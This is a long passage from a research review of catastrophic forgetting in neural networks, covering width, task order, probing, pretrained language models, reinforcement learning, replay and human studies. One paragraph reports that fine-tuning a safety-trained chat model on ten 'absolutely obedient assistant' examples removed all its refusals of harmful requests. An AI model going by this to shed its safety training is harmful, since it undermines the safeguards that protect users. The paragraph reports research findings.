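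However, the striped patterns exaggerate the importance of meaning. In one random pair, the categories centred on spacings of 0.32 and 0.52 in the first task, and 0.56 and 0.76 in the second. A pattern with a spacing of 0.54 therefore belongs to the higher category in the first task and the lower one in the second. The network had a single output and no signal indicating the task, so no weights could have classified that pattern correctly in both. Some of this forgetting comes from the kind of contradiction between tasks that McCloskey and Cohen had tried to remove with context units. Bell and Lawrence also reported that larger perceptual shifts went with less forgetting, but they had fixed the total distance between tasks, so a larger perceptual shift always meant a smaller semantic one.

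Their most useful finding may be that forgetting can be predicted before training on the second task begins. The largest component of the second task's gradient, computed at that point, correlated with later forgetting at 0.87 for the striped patterns, 0.83 for the digits and 0.67 for the photographs. The same measure for the first task did not predict forgetting.

### Wider networks

Between 1989 and 1992, several researchers found that adding hidden units did not reduce forgetting. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) found that networks with more units per hidden layer forgot less. In one test, networks with two hidden layers learned handwritten digits at five rotations from upright to 90 degrees, with each rotation learned as a separate task, one after another. The table gives the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its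 final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units per hidden layer | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36.9 | 65.9% |
| 128 | 31.5 | 70.8% |
| 512 | 29.6 | 72.6% |
| 2,048 | 26.7 | 75.2% |

Making the layers 64 times as wide cut forgetting by a little over a quarter. Adding layers did not help. A network with eight layers of 128 units forgot 35.4 points, while one with two layers of 256 units and only slightly more weights forgot 31.4.

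Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested several reasons, and the most important for later work is called lazy training. Suppose the output has to rise by 1 and every hidden unit feeding it has an activation of 1. With 100 hidden units, each outgoing weight can rise by 0.01. With 10,000, each can rise by 0.0001, and the weight vector as a whole moves only a tenth as far. The weights and hidden features of a very wide network may therefore stay close to where they started, leaving old answers less disturbed.

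But Ramasesh and colleagues had found almost no effect of width in image networks whose number of weights varied about tenfold. The length of training probably explains much of the disagreement. Ramasesh and colleagues trained their networks on each task until they made no errors on the training images, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues stopped after five epochs. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested this directly and found that extra width prevented forgetting only when training stopped before the networks reached high accuracy on each task.

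*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) gave a more general account. They widened networks in two ways. With the usual settings, the hidden features change less as the network gets wider, but with a different scaling of the outputs and the learning rate, they change as much in a wide network as in a narrow one. Width reduced forgetting only with the usual settings. They also repeated the 2023 experiment and found that longer training took the networks further from the lazy regime. On this account, width helps only when it makes the features change less.

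However, a network that hardly changes its features also learns less well. When Graldi and colleagues trained on all the classes at once, more feature learning always helped. When the classes arrived in sequence, final accuracy was highest with about a tenth of the full amount of feature learning, and the best amount was even lower for less similar tasks. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) confirms in theory that width benefits lazy networks when training stops early.

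The 1989 results are consistent with these findings. Both sides trained their networks to high accuracy, and Hetherington and Seidenberg compared layers of at most 50 hidden units. If the gain from width was as gradual as in the table above, they could easily have missed it. The old conclusion that size does not help was too broad, but nobody has found that width alone comes close to eliminating forgetting.

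### Tasks that come once and tasks that come back

The effect of training order is easiest to analyse in a linear unit. Evron and colleagues assumed that the unit learns each task perfectly before the next begins, without revisiting earlier tasks, and that some set of weights would satisfy all the tasks. The second assumption excludes contradictory material, such as "dax" having a different answer in each of two lists with no cue to show which list applies.

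Even so, if each task comes only once, the unit can forget almost everything. Forgetting is worst when the material drifts gradually. In the table of angles above, going straight from item 1 to an orthogonal item does no damage. If training instead covers the same 90 degrees in nine steps of 10 degrees, the squared error on item 1 can reach 76 per cent of the largest value the theory allows. With 90 steps of 1 degree, it can reach 97 per cent. Each correction is tiny, but they all push the output for item 1 in the same direction. Gradual change alone therefore does not prevent forgetting, so the protection in Hetherington and Seidenberg's schedule must have come from keeping old problems in training while new ones arrived.

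Repetition changes the result. If the tasks return again and again, either in a fixed cycle or in random order, the worst possible forgetting shrinks towards zero, even though the unit still trains on one task at a time. For a fixed cycle of T tasks, Evron and colleagues proved that after k blocks of training the forgetting is at most T²/√k, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. For random order, the limit on the average forgetting is

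9(d − r)/k

where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent constraints that a task places on them. This limit doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Random order also did better in their simulation, and Murre had likewise found random reminders more effective than a moving window.

These limits guarantee that recovery happens eventually, but not quickly. With ten tasks in a cycle, T²/√k falls below 1 only after 10,000 blocks, so it is uninformative before then. A second limit, which accounts for the number of weights, can be tighter.

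Repetition also changes which pairs of tasks cause the most forgetting. After one round of two tasks, the squared error is largest when the angle between them is 45 degrees, where it can reach 0.25, compared with 0.06 at 15 degrees. After ten rounds, the error is below one millionth at 45 degrees but can still be 0.018 at 15 degrees. Very similar tasks cause little damage at first, but the unit's weights are slow to reach values that satisfy both. An experiment that ends after two blocks can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about similarity from one that continues.

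The theory supports McCloskey and Cohen's side of the 1989 debate when old material never returns, since a network can still forget severely even if it has enough weights to store everything. It also supports Hetherington and Seidenberg in that old and new material need not be fully mixed, because training on the tasks in recurring blocks is eventually enough. But the old tasks still have to return, which was French's objection to rehearsal.

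When a network can replay only some old examples, the choice of examples affects how much it forgets. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) divided 100 classes of photographs into two tasks and recorded when each network began to classify each image correctly. After the second task, the networks still remembered most of the images they had learned early in the first, but had forgotten most of those they had learned late. With a larger store of old examples to replay, they retained the same images and some they had learned more slowly. Hacohen and Tuytelaars therefore excluded the examples learned fastest and slowest from replay, since the network would remember the fastest anyway and probably forget the slowest. This improved a range of existing replay methods.

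### What a probe finds

All of these studies measure forgetting by the network's own answers or errors. Probing, like Hetherington and Seidenberg's savings measure, tests for knowledge that can remain even when the network answers wrongly. The researcher freezes the network after the second task, feeds it examples from the first, and trains a new output layer to produce the first task's answers from the network's internal activity. If the new layer succeeds, the hidden layers still carry the information needed for the first task.

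Ramasesh and colleagues did this with their image networks, using a linear classifier that took the activity at every stage of the network as input. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the activity of a network with random weights.

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
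| Probe after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Probe of an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The probe recovered between 83 and 96 per cent of the lost accuracy. It also relied more on the earlier layers than a probe of the same network did before the second task, which fits the finding that the layers near the output change most. The 2025 study of replay described earlier found a similar gap.

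Probing and savings both require training on old material. Savings measures how quickly the whole network recovers when all its weights can change, while probing freezes the hidden layers and measures how well a new output layer can do. A network could therefore do well on a probe but relearn slowly, or do badly but relearn quickly because a small change to its hidden weights would restore the old features. A linear probe can also miss information that only a more complex classifier could extract.

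The more serious risk is overestimating what the network remembers. The probe is trained on labelled examples from the old task, so it can succeed using features that the network never learned from that task. An untrained network is a weak control for this. A network trained only on the second task would be better, because learning to recognise frogs and horses probably produces features that also help with cats and deer. Hetherington and Seidenberg's savings test had a similar weakness.

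For arbitrary facts, a successful probe shows even less. As long as the hidden layer responds differently to each syllable, a new output layer can learn to produce "regal" for "dax", even if the network was never trained on that pair. Probing can therefore show that a network has kept useful representations of its inputs, but not that it has kept the pairs, which is what McCloskey and Cohen tested with their word lists.

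## Forgetting in large pretrained models

In 1993 McRae and Hetherington reported that interference disappeared in small networks that already had relevant knowledge. Developers now test that idea, usually unintentionally, whenever they adapt a large model. They pretrain it on an enormous collection of text or images, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning seldom reuses the pretraining data, so training is sequential, but the model starts fine-tuning with far more prior knowledge than any network of the 1990s had.

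Large models also allow a better test of Hetherington and Seidenberg's argument that a network may keep much of what it seems to lose. A researcher can teach a model thousands of arbitrary facts, let it forget them, and retrain it on some of them to see whether it recalls the others too.

### What pretraining protects

In a 2022 study of scale, Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained image networks of several sizes on about 14 million photographs in some 26,000 categories, then trained each network on two sets of five CIFAR-10 classes, one after the other, with a separate output layer for each set. Among the vision transformers, the smallest, with 5.7 million weights, lost about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first set while learning the second. The largest, with 86.7 million weights, lost less than half a point. In earlier work on similar splits, a standard network without pretraining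 lost close to 40 points, or 20 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

Pretrained networks also learn the first task better, which could distort the comparison. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore stopped fine-tuning some pretrained networks early, so that they started the second task with the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch. The pretrained ones still forgot less. Larger size helped only if the network was pretrained. Without pretraining, networks with 14 million and 63 million weights forgot about equally.

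Hetherington had argued that prior knowledge helps by reducing overlap, and measurements by Ramasesh and colleagues fit his explanation. They compared the hidden activity that different classes produced, on a scale where 0 means the patterns are orthogonal. The average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a network trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained network of the same design. Overlap also shrank as pretrained networks got larger.

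Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, made a similar comparison with text and images. For text they used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights. For images, they removed 267 categories from the pretraining data that resembled classes in one of the test collections. The table gives the average fall, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy after five tasks in sequence.

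| Tasks | Random starting weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Question topics from one text collection | 26.4 | 9.5 |
| Five different text collections | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| Classes from one image collection | 23.7 | 7.1 |
| Five different image collections | 51.5 | 38.3 |

Pretraining helped in every case, but it helped least when the images came from very different collections. On the five text collections, it reduced forgetting more than replay did. A network that started from random weights and replayed a few stored examples still lost 21.6 points.

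The kind of pretraining may matter too. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that pretraining without labels greatly reduces forgetting, while pretraining with labels makes performance worse. Ramasesh and colleagues, however, found that both kinds helped.

Mehta and colleagues explain the benefit by the shape of the error surface. If training on a new task changes the weights by Δw, the rise in error on the old task is approximately at most

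½ λ ‖Δw‖²

where λ is the steepest curvature of the old task's error around the old solution. If the weights move a distance of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 when λ is 100 but only 0.05 when λ is 10. A network in a flat region can therefore change a good deal without losing much. In their plots, pretrained networks moved about as far as the others, but the error on the first task rose much less.

This explanation fits the results for images better than those for text. On the five image collections, pretraining reduced measured sharpness from 2.1 to 0.1. On the question topics, it reduced sharpness by less than a fifth but forgetting by almost two-thirds, so something else, perhaps lower overlap, must account for most of the benefit there.

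The effect of size was also less consistent in their experiments. Over the five text collections, forgetting fell from 16.7 points in DistilBERT to 10.2 in BERT-large, a related model with five times as many weights. Over a sequence of 15 more varied tasks, forgetting rose from 18.8 points to 23.4. BERT-large still finished with the higher average accuracy, 53.8 per cent against 47.0, because it had initially learned each task better. Mehta and colleagues write that larger models forget less on both sequences, but their figures support this only for the shorter one.

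All these results concern tasks that a network learned after pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning damaged the pretrained knowledge itself, and found that it often did. The table shows accuracy on the original 26,000 categories before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or photographs of house numbers.

| Network | After pretraining | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
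|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ResNet | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Largest vision transformer | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

The largest ResNet forgot very little from one later task to the next, but after learning house numbers it got almost every original category wrong. A probe or a savings test might have shown that many of the features survived. Still, prior knowledge evidently can reduce the forgetting of later tasks even though it can itself be forgotten.

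### Larger language models that lost more

People who fine-tune a language model usually want to keep what it learned in pretraining. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, measured how much of it survives. They trained versions of a model called BLOOMZ on five tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. After each task they tested the model's general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Their forgetting score is the percentage drop from the original result, averaged over the five stages. These are the results for general knowledge:

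| Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after all five tasks | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

Luo and colleagues suggest that forgetting seems to get worse with size because the largest model started with the highest score and every model ended near chance. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that larger models forget less. Most of the questions had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The largest model's accuracy fell from 8.1 points above chance to 0.6, and the others lost all of their accuracy above chance. On reasoning, where the scores did not all fall to the same level, the largest model lost more than the smallest but still finished with a higher score, 49.2 per cent against 42.0.

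After the five tasks, the largest model chose the stereotyped sentence from a pair 60.6 per cent of the time, down from 65.8. Luo and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias, but a model that was losing its ability to tell sentences apart would also move towards chance, which is 50 per cent.

The difference in model size does not explain why the two studies disagree. Ramasesh and colleagues ran a small test on language models with between 57 million and 8.6 billion weights, and the larger ones did better. They trained the models on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and measured how well the models predicted the next piece of text from each source. Both sources are ordinary prose, much like the pretraining data. Luo and colleagues instead used five tasks that called for particular kinds of answer, and tested the models on abilities that those tasks did not train.

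The measures also favour different models. Ramasesh and colleagues looked for the best combination of accuracy on the old and new tasks, which favours a model that starts with high accuracy. But such a model also has more accuracy to lose, which can make its percentage drop larger. A model can therefore do better on the first measure and worse on the second, as BERT-large did on Mehta and colleagues' 15 tasks.

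Training between pretraining and the new tasks can also affect how much a model forgets. The general knowledge score of LLaMA-7B, another language model, fell from 37.3 to 24.1 per cent over the five tasks. The score of Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, fell only from 39.3 to 29.9 per cent. The benefit was less clear for BLOOMZ, an instruction-trained version of the model BLOOM. BLOOMZ had a worse forgetting score than BLOOM, although it started higher and finished slightly ahead.

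### Losses that retraining reverses

Luo and colleagues' scores cannot show whether the models had lost their knowledge or merely stopped using it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that in much apparent forgetting, the models still have the knowledge but have stopped using it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. Its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 100 per cent to zero. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rate returned to about 99 per cent. The original safety training might have survived, but ten refusals might also be enough to make almost any model refuse, including one with no safety training. A test on harmful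 requests alone cannot rule out the second explanation.

Their main experiment is much better controlled. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them, and then on questions about the same people, such as when one of them was born. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

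To find out what remained, Zheng and colleagues took saved copies of the model, retrained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the model could answer the test questions only if it still held those facts. Retraining restored accuracy to nearly 100 per cent in the copy saved after the first 150 steps of the new task, and to 96 per cent in the copy saved at the end.

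The 1989 savings test lacked a control of this kind. Here, general knowledge of how to answer questions cannot explain the recovery, because it would not supply the dates. About 4 per cent of the answers did not come back, so some knowledge was probably lost, or at least this retraining could not recover it. The retraining also used far more examples than the ten in the safety experiment, since it included half of the questions, the equivalent of about 50,000 people.

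Zheng and colleagues describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. A product would be a better description, because neither part is much use without the other. The model kept nearly all the facts but could answer only a tenth of the questions.

They traced the early collapse mainly to the layers nearest the input. In those first 150 steps, the weights moved within nearly the same set of directions as when the model learned to answer the original questions, which suggests that the new training was undoing that learning. In the image networks that Ramasesh and colleagues studied in 2020, by contrast, the layers near the output caused most of the forgetting. Which layers cause the most forgetting evidently depends on the network and the task.

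The next table compares several remedies on the invented people. Accuracy on the new people was above 99 per cent in every case.

| Method | Accuracy on the original people |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| EWC | 13.5% |
| Replaying questions and answers that the model generated | 18.9% |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 80.6% |

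Freezing layers requires no old data, but it limits what a model can learn. When Zheng and colleagues froze six layers of the safety-trained model before training it on the ten harmful examples, harmful requests succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time, instead of 99.8 per cent. When they froze six layers of another model that had to learn ten batches of new facts, its score fell from 62.5 to 51.5 per cent.

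### Recovery before the material returns

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain their model on old questions to bring the answers back. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found in *Reawakening knowledge* that a model can partly recover a document while training only on other documents.

One experiment used Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with a billion weights, and 100 news articles. The model trained on each article in turn for ten steps, and went through the list five times in the same order. During the second pass, its error on the first article rose as expected until about the sixtieth article, then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass.

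Yang and colleagues measure this with a recovery score:

(highest error − error just before the article returns) / (highest error − error just after the previous training on it)

If the error on an article is 1 right after the model trains on it, rises to 3, and then falls to 2 before the model sees the article again, the score is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half.

The recovery depends on repeating the articles in a fixed order. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles on each pass, the error on the first one kept rising until that article came up again. Harvey and Stone had also seen old associations improve during unrelated training, but they attributed this to the geometry of the weights, an explanation that requires no particular order. In the fixed cycle, neighbouring articles seem to become linked. Training on one article reduces the error on those close to it in the list, nearly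 as much for the one before as for the one after. The model never received two articles in the same input, so it could not have learned their order by reading one after another.

A toy model reproduces the effect with two sets of weights. One set changes slowly, while the other is set directly to the solution for the current item. Each slow change moves the representation of that item towards the solution left by the previous item, and over many cycles the items arrange themselves in a circle. In Pythia, the weights of the last layer traced a similar loop once per pass. Overlap, which French had blamed for forgetting, helps here because items that share weights also need similar changes to those weights.

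Recovery was stronger in larger models and increased sharply between 160 million and 410 million weights. It also appeared in models without pretraining, though less strongly. Random changes to the text weakened it, and so did longer articles when the number of training steps stayed the same.

The fixed order had a practical benefit too. Yang and colleagues measured the error on each article just before training on it, from the second pass onwards. For the billion-weight model, the error averaged 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. So a high error mid-cycle does not mean that the model has permanently lost an article. But the model had already been through the same cycle at least once, and the effect does not protect material that never returns.

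### Why the training method matters

The fine-tuning discussed so far has mostly been supervised, meaning the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

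The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at the same level of success on the new task. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the model improved through reinforcement learning, but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was largest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss on the other tests.

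Shenfeld and colleagues relate the difference to how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model, π(y) is its probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. They average the result over questions from the new task, so the calculation needs no old data.

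To study this cheaply, they used a small network that had to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that the image shows a 4, and that the original network hesitates between three labels. The following example compares two ways of becoming 99 per cent correct:

| Label | Original network | After rewarding its own correct labels | After supervised training on the label "8" |
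|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.985 |
| 9 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.18 | 2.91 |

Reinforcement learning shifts probability from the wrong label to the correct ones and roughly preserves the relative probabilities of 4 and 8. The supervised label is also correct, but training on it moves probability away from an equally correct answer that the network had rated more probable.

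The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of that it forgot. The KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across both methods, and 71 per cent in the language models. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors in the small network, explaining only 58 per cent even when weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC. There was sometimes no forgetting after a large change and a lot after a small one.

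Two further experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is not uniquely good at preventing forgetting. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. They also tested whether the benefit came from penalising wrong answers. A method that used only the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities well, but one that penalised another model's wrong answers did not.

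They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning settles on the successful solution closest to the original model. However, the proof swaps the two distributions when measuring distance, and that version predicted forgetting slightly less well in the experiments. They also say they cannot explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and do not know whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

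Part of the reason may be that larger errors on new items do more damage to old ones, as in the three-weight example. A model's own answers rarely include one to which it gives a very low probability, so training on them tends to produce smaller errors. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Supervised data contain many "confident conflicts", words or parts of words to which the model gives a low probability while giving a high probability to something else. Leaving these out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's tests.

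McCloskey and Cohen's second word list consisted of confident conflicts, such as "keen" for "dax". Leaving such items out would protect the network's memory of the first list only by preventing it from learning the second. The remedy makes sense when the conflicting words are matters of style, but not when they are the new facts the model is supposed to learn.

Training on correct examples in an unfamiliar style can still cause a model to forget earlier learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this mathematically for a simple linear classifier. When supervised training makes the classifier favor one of several correct responses, it can also shift the boundary between right and wrong responses for earlier inputs. Exact reinforcement learning from a symmetric start does not cause this shift in the same model.

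Reinforcement learning does not prevent all forgetting, though. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test problems while models train on mathematics and coding. A model's average score can improve even as it gets worse at particular problems, and it does not recover all of these losses. Replay reduced the losses in models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

### Mixing old data into new training

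Replay is still a standard remedy for forgetting when developers fine-tune a model, and a small amount often helps. Luo and colleagues added 10,000 general instructions to their five tasks. LLaMA-7B's score on one part of the knowledge test then fell from 34.7 to 30 per cent, rather than to 26.8 per cent as it had without them.

More recent results are better. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested language models with 7 to 8 billion weights on a standard sequence of tasks. In the worst case, a model lost 13.9 points on earlier tasks after plain supervised training. Replaying the model's own outputs prevented most of this forgetting, reducing the loss to 2.3 points with a 1 per cent replay budget and 0.7 points with 10 per cent. The loss with 1 per cent was 46 per cent smaller than with ordinary replay, which implies that ordinary replay left a loss of about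 4.2 points.

Which old material to replay depends on what the developer wants to preserve. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in models with up to 80 billion weights after several kinds of further training. It found changes well beyond the loss of facts, including pronounced drift in robustness and default behaviour. A developer who replays factual questions and tests only factual knowledge could miss these changes.

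People who fine-tune a model often do not have its original training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) had the model generate text before the new training, and during that training penalised it if its predictions on the text changed. This is close to Robins's pseudorehearsal, except that a language model can produce realistic examples instead of random patterns. The method nearly eliminated forgetting and allowed fast training. Without replay, a low learning rate reduced forgetting but required many more steps.

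Generated replay did badly in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people. Fewer than a fifth of the generated samples were usable, and nearly half were made up. Training on a single invented answer teaches the model something false, whereas Marek and colleagues' penalty preserves the old model's whole range of probabilities. This may explain much of the difference in results, although the models and materials also differed.

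Marek and colleagues also found that replay could not fully prevent forgetting in a model with little spare capacity. They trained a small language model on English and Spanish until it was nearly full, then continued with Spanish alone. The model could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, and a stronger penalty preserved more English but reduced the improvement in Spanish. McCloskey and Cohen's networks had enough capacity for both sets of facts, but a nearly full model cannot hold everything even with an ideal training order.

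## Whether people forget as networks do

McCloskey and Cohen's argument depended on the premise that people, unlike networks, keep much of what they have learned when they learn something new. Many researchers still assume this. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2023), for example, says that humans "seem to have evolved ways to circumvent this problem". Experiments on children, infants, rats and adults suggest that the premise holds for some kinds of learning and much less for others.

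### Children who start to add worse

In *Starting to add worse*, Miller and Paredes (1990) studied whether learning to multiply makes people worse at adding. In their first study, third-graders, fifth-graders and adults answered single-digit problems, with the two operations either mixed or in separate blocks. Knowledge of one operation interfered with the other at every age, most strongly in the youngest children. All groups were much more likely to answer an addition problem with the product (12 for 3 + 4) than a multiplication problem with the sum (7 for 3 × 4).

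The second study followed second-, third- and fourth-graders for five months. Second-graders in advanced maths classes and third-graders in regular ones tended to become slower at addition over the year, while fourth-graders became faster. Children who could multiply did not become slower at multiplication.

So learning new arithmetic can harm old arithmetic, but the harm was much milder than the collapse of McCloskey and Cohen's network. The children took longer to answer problems like 3 + 4 but could still answer them. The fourth-graders' improvement suggests that the slowing is temporary, although they were not the same children who had slowed down.

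The two cases are not strictly comparable. Miller and Paredes did not test whether learning 2 + 7 disturbs 1 + 7, and the children probably kept using addition while they learned to multiply, which may have limited the interference. But the children's errors are the kind that overlapping inputs would produce. In the code McCloskey and Cohen used, the inputs for 3 + 4 and 3 × 4 share six of their seven active units, as many as 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 share.

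### Cats, then dogs

Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002), in *Asymmetric interference in 3- to 4-month-olds’ sequential category learning*, used a network to predict forgetting in infants before anyone had looked for it. The network, an encoder, learned to reproduce ten measurements, such as head length and ear separation, taken from photographs of cats and dogs. Infants look longer at unfamiliar things, so the researchers used the network's error on a picture to predict how long an infant would look at it.

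The dogs in the photographs varied more than the cats. Most of the cats had measurements within the normal range for dogs, but most of the dogs fell outside the range for cats. Networks that learned cats and then dogs therefore lost much of their cat category, while those that learned dogs first kept their dog category intact. An earlier theory had predicted that learning a second category would sharpen the first by giving infants something to contrast it with.

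The researchers then tested 48 infants aged three to four months. Half saw 12 cats, two at a time, for a total of 90 seconds. As a test, they then saw a new cat and a new dog side by side. Next they saw four dogs for 30 seconds and took the same kind of test. The other half saw dogs first, then cats.

| Order | Measure | After the first category | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, then dogs | Share of looking time spent on the new dog | 57.0% | 46.6% |
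| Dogs, then cats | Share of looking time spent on the new cat | 51.8% | 44.7% |

Only the 57.0 per cent figure differed significantly from an even split. As the network had predicted, infants who had learned about cats preferred to look at a dog, and the preference disappeared after they had seen four dogs.

However, these figures do not establish that the infants forgot the cats. Both groups looked less at the kind of animal they had just seen, by about 10 points in one group and 7 in the other, so the first group may just have got used to dogs. The researchers could see that the network's error on new cats had risen, but a preference between two pictures cannot show whether cats had become more novel to the infants or dogs less so. Mareschal and colleagues also limited their claim to short-term visual memory, and pointed to ample evidence that infants have robust long-term memory.

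### Rats that relearn an interval

The best candidate for complete forgetting in an animal is a rat experiment in French's 1999 review, in which learning to expect food after 8 seconds seemed to erase an earlier interval of 40 seconds. *Modeling time perception in rats* (French and Ferrara, 1999) reports that fifteen rats pressed a lever for food, with 14 days at the 40-second interval and then 10 days at the 8-second interval. On the 15 per cent of trials when no food came, the moment when the rats pressed fastest showed when they expected it.

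French and Ferrara add a better comparison than the one in the review, from earlier work in which rats took as long to relearn an old interval as to learn a new one. The rats had therefore retained nothing of the old interval, as measured by savings in relearning time.

A small backpropagation network behaved much like the rats. When the 40-second interval returned after sequential training, the network's error jumped to 0.7 and stayed above 0.4 for several sessions. Training on both intervals together produced no such jump in the network and had also let the rats switch quickly.

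But a rat that stops expecting food at 40 seconds may not have forgotten anything. No signal told the rats which interval applied, so after ten days of food at 8 seconds it made sense to press at 8 seconds. How fast they changed back may have depended on how fast they noticed the rule had changed. Their 25 sessions with both intervals could have taught them that either was possible, and that alone might have made later switches faster.

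The earlier study, *Adjusting to changes in the time of reinforcement* (Lejeune, Ferrara and colleagues, 1997), gives some reason to take this seriously. Thirty rats had a usual interval of 20 seconds, with shifts to other intervals between 10 and 40 seconds. When the interval became longer, as in the return from 8 to 40 seconds, the time at which a rat expected food usually jumped abruptly. This looks more like a change of expectation than the gradual overwriting of a memory, although a gradual underlying change can also produce an abrupt change in behaviour.

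French and Ferrara did not extend their conclusion to people, writing that catastrophic interference effectively "does not exist in healthy adult humans". They suggested that the hippocampus might not protect a rat's memory for time intervals the way it protects other memories.

### Adults learning lists and sequences

In *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks* (2004), Ans, Rousset and colleagues gave people and networks much the same task. Thirty-two students learned four sequences of five characters, such as W, 5, N, G, P, until they could recall all four without a mistake. They then studied a new nine-character sequence 20 times. After the first, fifth, tenth and twentieth presentations, they had to recall one of the old sequences, a different one each time.

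By the end, the students got 99 per cent of the new sequence right. Their average score on the old sequences fell until the fifth presentation of the new one, but never below 60 per cent. It then rose significantly by the tenth, although nobody had shown them the old sequences again. Recalling one old sequence may have helped them with the others.

An ordinary network forgot severely on the same task. A pair of networks that rehearsed with pseudopatterns showed a dip and recovery like the students' and finished with almost no loss. This is good evidence for McCloskey and Cohen's premise, because the sequences were arbitrary, the schedule was strictly blocked, and the students did not forget as severely as the ordinary network. But the experiment was short, and it left out three students who could not learn the first sequences within 50 minutes.

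In 2001 Daniel Mirman and Michael Spivey had volunteers learn lists of paired nonsense syllables. Those whose lists followed a pattern showed significantly more retroactive interference than those whose pairs were arbitrary. Mirman and Spivey argued that learning by pattern causes severe interference in people as well as networks, and that people can also learn in another way when there is no pattern to find. If they are right, people are especially unlike a backpropagation network when learning arbitrary pairs like those Barnes and Underwood used, and the 1989 comparison made the difference look more general than it is.

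### Blocked training that helps people

Hetherington and Seidenberg had defended the network partly by arguing that people rarely learn in strict blocks. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, tested what happens when they do. About 200 adults had to decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Success depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and how branchy it was in the other, and participants had to work out these rules from the results. A picture of the garden appeared at the start of each trial.

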